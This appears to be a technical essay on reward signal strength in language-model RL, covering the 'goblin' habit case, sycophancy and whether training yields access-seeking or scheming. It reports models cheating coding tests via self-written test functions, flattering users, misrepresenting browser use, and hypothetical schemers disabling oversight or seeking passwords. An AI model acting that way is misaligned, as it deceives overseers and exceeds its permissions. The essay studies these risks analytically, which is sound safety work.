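Many recent recipes for math and other checkable tasks have dropped the penalty. Khatri and colleagues don't use one, in line with other large-scale training reports they cite, and neither do Kim and colleagues. *Frontier Learning* uses no penalty in its shorter runs and a coefficient of 0.0001 in its 500-update runs, to keep them stable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength depends on the subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

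Other recipes keep a small one. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical claims, uses 0.001 and notes that this leaves the policy substantial freedom to change. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) uses 0.001 in one training configuration and 0.005 in another.

The case for a penalty is strongest when the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants. Lambert explains that training on a reward model's scores needs some restraint because it is prone to over-optimization, in which the policy exploits the model's errors. But a penalty has the same effect whether a behavior's reward comes from such an error or from a real benefit, so a coefficient large enough to hold back a grader's one-point bias toward a confident tone also holds back every useful habit worth one point.

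### How much can one reward teach?

A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Thinking Machines, an AI company, used this limit to explain why reinforcement learning works with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On math problems, a model trained with the smallest possible matrices, about 3 million parameters, did as well as one in which all 8 billion parameters were trained.

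In a REINFORCE update, given the training history, the policy alone determines the probability of each response and its gradient. The reward function affects the update only through the advantage estimate, which is a single number, so an update from one episode can't contain more information about the reward function than that number does. By this count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero got at most about one bit per episode, or about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes, however long its responses were.

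Each reward provides very little information about any one weak habit. Suppose we know that rereading changes the success rate by one percentage point, but not whether it raises or lowers it, and the model rereads half the time. One reward then provides about 0.00007 bits about the direction, so determining it takes at least 14,000 episodes. But the same reward can provide evidence about thousands of such habits at once, as long as they vary independently between responses.

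Thinking Machines point out that one bit per episode is an upper limit. A policy that never succeeds, for example, gets zero bits because all its rewards are the same. They also note that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also learned to predict its environment could extract more information from the same episode.

*sft v rl* (2025) collects further objections. Rishabh Agarwal, one of Khatri's co-authors, argues that a success with odds of one in a million should change a model more than a success with odds of one in ten. The rarer success does convey more, about 20 bits instead of 3, but it happens so seldom that the average is only about 0.00002 bits per episode. Susan Zhang argues that the limit comes from giving one reward per response, and that rewards for individual tokens or steps could convey more as responses get longer. A reward given right after a weak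 habit appears would also avoid most of the noise from the rest of the response.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that rewards provide few bits but denies that this makes reinforcement learning weak. Pretraining provides far more bits, but nearly all of them are about predicting particular words, while the few from a reward are all about success at the task. This would explain why a model can improve markedly in as few as ten updates. The argument applies to behaviors that determine whether a response succeeds, such as giving the answer in the required format. It doesn't apply to a habit that raises the reward by a fifth of a point, because nearly all the information in the reward is about other things that affect success.

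## ChatGPT's goblins: a rewarded habit in production training

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in its metaphors, and later other creatures too. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used in training, so the case can be compared with the theory, which so far has rested mostly on simulations and research models.

### How OpenAI found the source

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign of the habit came after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to have those words included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases did not seem especially alarming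 at the time.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026. This time OpenAI noticed that the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Selecting it added a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The prompt described a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

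A prompt that asks for playful language might lead to more mentions of goblins even if training had never rewarded them, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

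OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21, the smallest number for which a whole number of datasets (16) rounds to 76.2 percent. If there were 21 independent datasets and the reward had no overall tendency to favor creatures, it would still favor them in 16 or more datasets about 1.3 percent of the time. The true probability of a chance result like this is somewhat higher, because OpenAI singled out this reward after looking at several. With a hundred datasets, the same percentage would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

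The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favored goblins themselves or just playful writing. Responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. If only general playfulness raised the score, goblins would spread only as fast as playful passages became more common. If goblins themselves raised the score, they would also replace other metaphors within those passages. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in the same responses and scoring them again could test this.

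### From one prompt to the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses generated with the Nerdy prompt. But it found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt as in responses with it.

A simple model produces this pattern. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are a + c, where c depends on the system prompt and a is the same for every prompt. If training under the Nerdy prompt raises only a, the odds rise by the same factor under every prompt. If goblin mentions rose from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the Nerdy prompt, they would rise from 1 in 7,800 to about 1 in 2,600 without it. Most users would still rarely see a goblin, although training would have changed the policy for all of them.

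In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Every example mentioned a goblin and came with the same system prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 percent of its responses under the training prompt and 39 percent under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a rate of goblin mentions 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

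This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, while OpenAI compared proportional increases. In the example above, the gap between the two prompts widens from 1 to 3 points while the habit triples under both. ChatGPT's goblins were also highly concentrated in Nerdy responses.

A habit trained under one prompt can spread further to other prompts if the model had already learned it. Zhao and colleagues trained models under three different prompts and found goblins in an average of 0.4 percent of responses under other prompts. They then repeated this training on a model that had already learned the habit with no system prompt. Goblins appeared in 68 percent of this model's responses under other prompts, up from 46 percent after the training without a system prompt alone. If a developer's new model already has a habit in its ordinary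 style, rewarding that habit under one personality may therefore affect the other personalities much more.

The goblin experiments used imitation rather than rewards, but Zhao and colleagues also tested transfer with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems for 200 updates of 256 responses each, with a prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader accepted. It never cheated before training. Afterwards, it cheated in 50 percent of responses under the training prompt, 42 percent with no system prompt and 54 percent under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. A successful cheat received the same reward as a correct solution, so the habit that transferred had a large reward advantage.

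### When outputs become training data

OpenAI describes a second way the goblins could spread, through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made the tic more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were then used as fine-tuning examples, which made the model even more likely to produce it.

Training a model on its own outputs amplifies a habit only if the habit is more common in the training examples than in the outputs overall. If goblins appear in 2 percent of a model's responses and the model learns to imitate a random sample of those responses, it should still mention goblins about 2 percent of the time.

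Selecting responses by score can make goblins more common. Suppose 2 percent of responses mention goblins, and developers keep 30 percent of those and 25 percent of the rest because the goblin responses score slightly better. Goblins then appear in 2.4 percent of the kept examples. Five rounds of sampling, selecting and imitating would raise the share to about 4.8 percent, even without reinforcement learning in between.

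Moving responses from one prompt to another can have a larger effect. If developers removed the system prompt from some Nerdy responses and used them as ordinary examples, those examples would mention goblins at 78 times the usual rate. Replacing 1 percent of the ordinary examples this way would make goblins 77 percent more common in the data. OpenAI does not say how it selected the outputs or whether it kept their prompts, so we cannot estimate either effect for ChatGPT.

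### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. At the earlier proportions, moving all Nerdy users to ordinary responses would remove about two thirds of goblin mentions even if the model itself did not change. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words.

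OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words. OpenAI also found that "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" were used as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

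The habit appeared even without the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward, so the model's goblins could have come from that reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that GPT-5.5 should never talk about goblins, gremlins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction.

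Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts by adding a KL penalty that applied only when the model had no system prompt. In the goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, this reduced Qwen3-4B's goblin mentions under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding experiment, it nearly eliminated cheating under every prompt tested, including the training prompt. An ordinary KL penalty with the same coefficient also stopped the cheating. Accuracy under the training prompt was 41 percent with the ordinary penalty and 44 percent with the other, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

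### How large was the advantage?

OpenAI does not publish how much extra reward creature metaphors received. The 76.2 percent figure measures how often the reward favored creatures, and it could be the same for an average bonus of 0.001 or 0.5. OpenAI says that it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" to these metaphors, but it also introduces the case by explaining that "many small incentives" shape a model's behavior, which could suggest that a tiny advantage was enough.

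The missing absolute rates matter just as much, because under the two-action growth formula, the same relative rise implies very different advantages at different starting rates. A 175 percent rise means a word became 2.75 times as common, whether it started in one response in ten or one in ten thousand. The table gives the advantage that would make a habit 2.75 times as common in 1,000 noise-free updates at a learning rate of 1.

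| Starting frequency | Final frequency | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 27.5 percent | 0.009 |
| 1 percent | 2.75 percent | 0.07 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.275 percent | 0.64 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.0275 percent | 6.4 |

The last row is impossible if rewards are between 0 and 1. The table's numbers are not estimates for ChatGPT, because Adam, shared parameters and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would all change them. The 175 percent increase also compares ChatGPT before and after a release, so it includes the effect of every difference between the two models. Even if the percentage were precise, we could infer almost nothing about the advantage from it without a starting frequency.

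Goblins were probably much more common in training under the Nerdy prompt, where they earned a reward, than in ChatGPT as a whole, and the frequency in training is the relevant one. A small reward advantage is therefore more plausible than the overall rarity of goblins would suggest, but this does not show that the advantage was small.

### Flattery and a misused browser

OpenAI also connected rewards to sycophancy in GPT-4o, which became too eager to please and agree with users after an update in April 2025. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

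When a developer combines rewards, a habit's advantage is the weighted sum of its advantages under each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward lowers the score of a flattering response by 0.03 and user ratings raise it by 0.05. Flattery then has a net advantage of −0.002 if user ratings get 35 percent of the weight, and +0.002 if they get 40 percent. A small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training, and the net advantage can be small even when the effects of the individual rewards are much larger. The real advantage of sycophancy after the update may have been large.

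A third habit, "calculator hacking", began in OpenAI's models with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute rates for this habit, which are missing for the goblins. In the sampled ChatGPT conversations, it occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The paper does not identify a reward that caused the habit, so the case provides no evidence about the size of a reward advantage.

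Calculator hacking was noticeable even at a rate of 35 in 100,000 responses. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 responses would contain an example only about once every three updates. If the habit were equally rare in training, a run of a million responses with σ = 0.5 could reliably detect only an advantage of about 5 percentage points or more. A smaller advantage could still have had an effect if the habit was more common on certain training tasks.

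To estimate such rates before a release, Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user message and have the new model write the next response. Their method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It later predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate, mainly because the simulated environment did not match production closely enough. Goblin mentions should be easier to predict because a model can produce them without using tools.

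### Measurements that would settle it

OpenAI could answer much of the question from its existing training records. The most useful number would be the average difference in total reward between responses to the same prompt with and without creature words, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The total would have to include all the rewards used in training, because the Nerdy reward may have been only one of them.

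We could then use the number of Nerdy responses in training and the initial frequency of goblins among them to calculate whether the advantage exceeded the noise over the run. If goblins started in 2 percent of those responses and raised the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation, reaching an SNR of 2 would take about 20,000 Nerdy responses. If they raised it by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, it would take about 510,000.

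Separating the effect of the reward from that of the fine-tuning data would require new training runs. OpenAI could train four versions of a model from the same starting point: one with the Nerdy reward, one with creature words in the fine-tuning data, one with both, and one with neither. It could then count mentions of goblins after each stage of training. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

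Researchers could test whether a small advantage is enough for a habit to spread by giving a fixed bonus for the word "goblin" under one system prompt, without reusing any outputs as training data. They could compare runs with bonuses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to see how the spread depends on the size of the advantage, and include runs with no bonus to detect any growth caused by the training method itself. Counting the word under other prompts would also show whether the habit can transfer when its advantage is too small to make it common under the rewarded prompt.

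## Would training instill behaviors that help only slightly toward many goals?

Some behaviors help with almost any task, unlike a goblin metaphor, which earns extra reward only from a grader that happens to favor it. Getting more computing time, a password to another database or permission to keep running gives an agent more ways to succeed, whether its job is to repair software or book a flight. Researchers call these goals instrumental because they are useful for achieving other goals. The concern is that training on many ordinary tasks could make AI systems seek resources and access in general, even if these help only slightly with each task.

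### Useful behaviors and trained behaviors

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) summarizes the standard argument, citing Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. An agent can't achieve most goals once it is shut down, so for a wide range of goals it has a reason to stay on. Similar reasoning applies to gaining money and access and to keeping options open.

This argument is about what would help an agent that already has a goal and can work out how to reach it. Whether training produces agents that behave this way is a separate question. A policy-gradient update can reinforce a behavior only if the policy samples that behavior, and can do so reliably only if the gain in reward is distinguishable from the noise.

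Strong optimization might close this gap. If extra access raises the average reward even slightly, the average update favors seeking it, and enough training should make the behavior common. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in the comments on Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He expects that in a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions for their expected reward tends to outperform simply trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually select it over time. Lukas Finnveden added that a slight advantage might be enough if it is almost always present. For example, a model trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest.

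Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is always the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. He also points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making it their main aim. His essay is about whether agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO come to value reward itself. Seeking access is a different behavior, but the same objection applies whenever a policy can earn the reward just as well without seeking access.

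When access does help, the question is how large a slight advantage has to be, and we can calculate that.

### Half a percentage point

Suppose that seeking extra access raises an agent's success rate from 70.0 to 70.5 percent. The agent trains for about a million episodes, and the chance to seek access arises in 5 percent of them, or 50,000. It takes the chance 10 percent of the time. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward at this success rate is about 0.458, so the formula for two actions gives

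SNR = (0.005/0.458) × √(50,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.7.

At this SNR, the run pushes the behavior in the wrong direction about 23 percent of the time. With an advantage of 5 points, the SNR is about 7 and a push in the wrong direction is extremely unlikely. The table shows how other changes to the example affect the result.

| Change to the example | SNR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Advantage of 5 points | 7.3 |
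| 7.5 million episodes | 2.0 |
| Chance arises in 40 percent of episodes | 2.1 |
| Agent takes 0.1 percent of its chances | 0.08 |
| Agent takes 0.1 percent of its chances, advantage of 5 points | 0.8 |

These figures are for ideal conditions, in which the other 950,000 episodes don't affect the behavior at all.

Even when training reliably favors a behavior, it may not make the behavior much more common. With 1,024 episodes per update and a learning rate of 1, the average movement over the run raises the half-point behavior from 10 to only 10.2 percent of the chances to seek access, and the five-point behavior to about 12 percent.

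Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. He asks whether training might produce schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Some of his arguments depend on very small differences. In one rough calculation, a schemer uses ten of its 10,000 steps of computation, or 0.1 percent, to decide to perform well. A simpler goal might save it at most 0.0001 percent of its parameters. Carlsmith thinks that differences like these could easily be negligible compared with other factors, such as when the developer stops training.

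The SNR formula supports him. If the lost computing power lowered the success rate by 0.1 points and half of the million episodes contained the extra reasoning, the SNR would be only 1.1. The formula also shows that one training run can have different amounts of slack for different behaviors. In the access example, an advantage must be about 1.4 points to reach an SNR of 2, but a behavior present in half of this run's episodes needs only about 0.2 points.

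Carlsmith also illustrates how much many updates could do. Suppose, using his made-up ratio, that 2¹⁰⁰ goals lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each gradient step could rule out half of the possible goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to offset that ratio. Selection on a weak behavior is far slower. In the access example, doubling the odds of the behavior takes about 24,000 updates, even without noise.

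### Many tasks, one disposition

The calculation treats seeking extra access as a separate habit that training must reinforce in one kind of situation. But a model might have a single tendency to seek extra access that affects its behavior in many kinds of tasks. Each kind of task would then provide evidence about that same tendency.

If eight kinds of tasks each offer the half-point advantage in 5 percent of episodes, the advantage is available in 40 percent of episodes overall. The SNR is still 0.7 for each habit if the model learns eight separate ones, but it is √8 times as high, or 2.1, if the model has one shared tendency. Pooling k equally common kinds of tasks multiplies the SNR by √k, provided the average advantage stays the same.

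Turner considers whether broad training could instill reward-seeking in this way. Tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might all reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforces its own skills only in a narrow set of situations. He adds that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, so reward-seeking is only one of the motivations it could produce.

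There is some reason to expect a language model's tendencies to be shared across tasks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the later stages of training bring out and refine a single assistant character from the many that a model learned to simulate. Rewarded habits can also carry over to other system prompts, as the goblins and the coding exploit did. But neither the proposal nor those cases show that access-seeking in a database task and in a travel-booking task would be the same tendency.

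Pooling tasks also combines the behavior's harms with its benefits. Suppose that access raises success by half a point on five of the eight kinds of tasks and lowers it by half a point on the other three, perhaps because the agent wastes time. The average advantage of the shared tendency falls to 0.125 points and the SNR falls to about 0.5, which is lower than the SNR for one helpful kind of task alone. The model would earn more reward by learning when to seek access, but learning to distinguish the tasks takes more data than learning a general rule.

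A longer run would also raise the SNR. The original example needs 7.5 million episodes for an SNR of 2, and of the published runs compared earlier, only ScaleRL's longest exceeded that, with roughly 15.2 million responses. At that length, the example's SNR would be about 2.9. Carlsmith suggests that developers might be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

### Choosing a behavior without practice

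An agent that plans may seek access even if no update has reinforced that behavior. Suppose that planning, meaning working out which available steps would help with a task, raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on every kind of task, and that the agent plans in 10 percent of episodes. Over a million episodes, the SNR for planning is about 33, so training would reliably reinforce it. The model could then ask for a password as a step in its plan.

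The model can learn from the text it trained on earlier that a password opens a database, so it doesn't need thousands of episodes to discover this. The SNR limits what the model can learn from rewards about one specific behavior, but not what it can work out from its other knowledge.

Turner's essay relies on planning of this kind. He imagines an agent that has learned to care about putting trash away and understands that pressing its own reward button would reinforce button-pressing. It foresees that it would then put less trash away, so it leaves the button alone. His colleague Quintin Pope says in a footnote that the agent would probably still want control of the button, to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So an agent could seek power without having learned to seek reward or having been rewarded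 for seeking power before.

However, a planning agent won't necessarily seek every advantage. A gain of half a point may not be worth the extra steps or the risk of breaking a rule. An agent that cares only about finishing the current task within its instructions has much less reason to acquire access than one that wants to pursue a goal for years.

Reward noise also makes it hard for training to correct the planner. If seeking access lowered success by half a point, the SNR would again be 0.7, but the average update would make the behavior rarer. When the effect on reward is this small, whether the model seeks access may depend more on its existing knowledge and goals than on the reward.

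The behavioral selection model, which appeared in a post in December 2025, addresses the question of which goals a model ends up with. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains how it works. It considers different "cognitive patterns" inside an AI system that could be driving its actions, and asks which of them act during training in ways that most help them keep their influence once the system is in use. The post describes three kinds of patterns that would do well:

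- Fitness-seekers want reward, or continued influence, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence because it will help them pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

If selection is strong enough, all three behave the same way in training, but they can behave very differently afterward. A schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance. A kludge that learned to cheat on coding tests is less likely to do this competently, because the strategy is unfamiliar to it. The reward curve therefore can't show whether a model that seeks access in training would also seek it in other situations.

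Noise weakens the assumption that training selects whichever pattern earns the most reward. In the access example, a policy that always takes the chance has a success rate only 0.025 points higher across all episodes than one that never does, so training can't reliably rank them. A separate limitation, according to the follow-up post, is that the model leaves out how AI systems might change their own motivations through reflection and deliberation, which may be the most important influence. The post also predicts that cultural processes among AI systems will shape their motivations once the systems are stable enough to take part in them.

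An experiment could help distinguish whether a model seeks access because of planning or reinforcement. Researchers could include one kind of access in training, such as extra computing time, and leave out another, such as a password to a second database. If the trained model also sought the password, a habit of seeking computing time would not explain it. Comparing models trained with and without access to extra computing time would then show whether rewards for seeking it had made the model seek access more generally.

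### Penalties and untried behaviors

A small benefit is easy to cancel. Suppose a monitor catches some of the agent's attempts to gain access and gives those episodes a reward of zero. If it catches one attempt in 140, the half-point advantage disappears. Making the behavior reliably rarer over a million episodes takes a net disadvantage of about 1.4 points, so the monitor would have to catch about one attempt in 38. If the monitor recognizes only some kinds of access, the agent may learn to avoid those and keep seeking others.

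Carlsmith expects developers to train against power-seeking. An aim such as curiosity or power may be useful in many episodes, but he thinks it is not especially hard to add episodes that penalize a model for pursuing it. A model that isn't trying to hide its aims will pursue them in those episodes too, and the updates will change it. He sees several ways this could fail. Developers may not think of every situation they need to include. The model may also realize it is in training before they have finished, and then behave well only until training ends.

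In the discussion of Turner's essay, Steve Byrnes pointed out that regularization, meaning the parts of a training method that favor some solutions for reasons other than reward, can favor one policy even if another consistently earns slightly more reward. The KL penalty is one example. With a coefficient of 0.01, it limits a behavior that starts at 10 percent and has a half-point advantage to about 15.5 percent.

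An agent that seeks access at only 0.1 percent of its opportunities does so about 50 times in the whole run, which is too few for it to reliably learn even a five-point advantage. If it never seeks access, the rewards provide no direct evidence about the value of doing so.

Turner's case relies heavily on incomplete exploration. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require an agent to explore widely, but he notes that a real-world agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Christiano doubts that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to value completing tasks instead of reward unless the two agree perfectly in practice. Graders make mistakes, so an agent will often encounter cases where the two differ. This reply is strong for common grading errors but much weaker for an action the agent never takes, such as seizing control of the grading system.

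A behavior may also require several skills before it increases reward. If access helps only when the agent uses it well, and at first it does so only one time in ten, the average benefit of seeking access falls from 0.5 to 0.05 points. Carlsmith makes a similar objection to one route to scheming, in which training extends the time horizon of a model's goals from one episode to all of time. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can do this only if small changes in that direction already increase reward. He considers this a relatively strong objection but doesn't rule out such a path.

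### Why the optimum still matters

Even if small advantages often go unlearned, the policy that would earn the most reward is worth studying, mainly because later training may move closer to it. If that policy would seek dangerous kinds of access, a developer who relies on training to stop short of it needs a reason to expect that training will. Carlsmith argues that slack leaves room for many kinds of models, and he sees no strong reason to assume that the result will be one the developer wants. He leans toward preferring less slack because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

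Results about optimal policies can be misleading, however, because no network could store or compute the best action for every real-world situation. They are most useful for finding rewards that would lead to harmful behavior if training came close to maximizing them.

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when means are rewarded as if they were ends. A developer might reward progress toward a goal because rewards for success alone are too rare to learn from quickly. In the paper's simplest example, an agent cycles through a waiting state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large positive reward, M. The agent can choose to stay in the instrumental state, but after each visit to the goal it returns to the waiting state. It leaves the waiting state with only a small probability ε at each step, so it can't visit the goal often.

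Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. If the agent never lingers, a cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the training reward mistakenly gives 5 points instead of −1 for each step in the instrumental state. The agent can then earn 5 points per step by staying there forever, while continuing around the cycle earns only about 1.03 per step. Staying forever earns more whenever the mistaken reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε). In this example, that threshold is 0.99 points, less than 1 percent of the reward at the goal.

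The table shows the rewards per step for policies between these two extremes.

| Chance of staying another step in the instrumental state | Training reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 50 percent | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 90 percent | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 99 percent | 2.99 | 0.00 |
| 99.9 percent | 4.63 | −0.82 |
| 100 percent | 5.00 | −1.00 |

Their first theorem covers training rewards that are a weighted mixture of the true reward and the long-term value of each state. However small the fixed weight on long-term value, the policy with the highest training reward earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible, when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

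The theorem doesn't show that training will find that policy. Increasing the chance of staying from 0 to 50 percent raises the training reward by only 4 percent, so noise could hide the gain. As the chance approaches 100 percent, a given change in log-odds produces much larger gains. An agent that stopped training early might do almost as well as intended, while one that trained longer could do great harm by the true measure.

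Such errors can come from human preferences. People often choose an option because of what they expect it to lead to, and a standard method of learning rewards can treat that expectation as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the method can learn each state's long-term value instead of its reward. They point to agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The learned reward was high near the top of a ladder that an agent had to climb on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level.

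In these cases, a small mistake in the reward gives the instrumental behavior a large advantage. The same could happen with access-seeking. If a grader treats extra access as a sign of progress and adds 0.05 to the reward each time the agent seeks it, the advantage rises from 0.5 to 5.5 points and the SNR over a million episodes rises from 0.7 to about 8. Training would then reliably reinforce access-seeking even though it hardly helps with the task.
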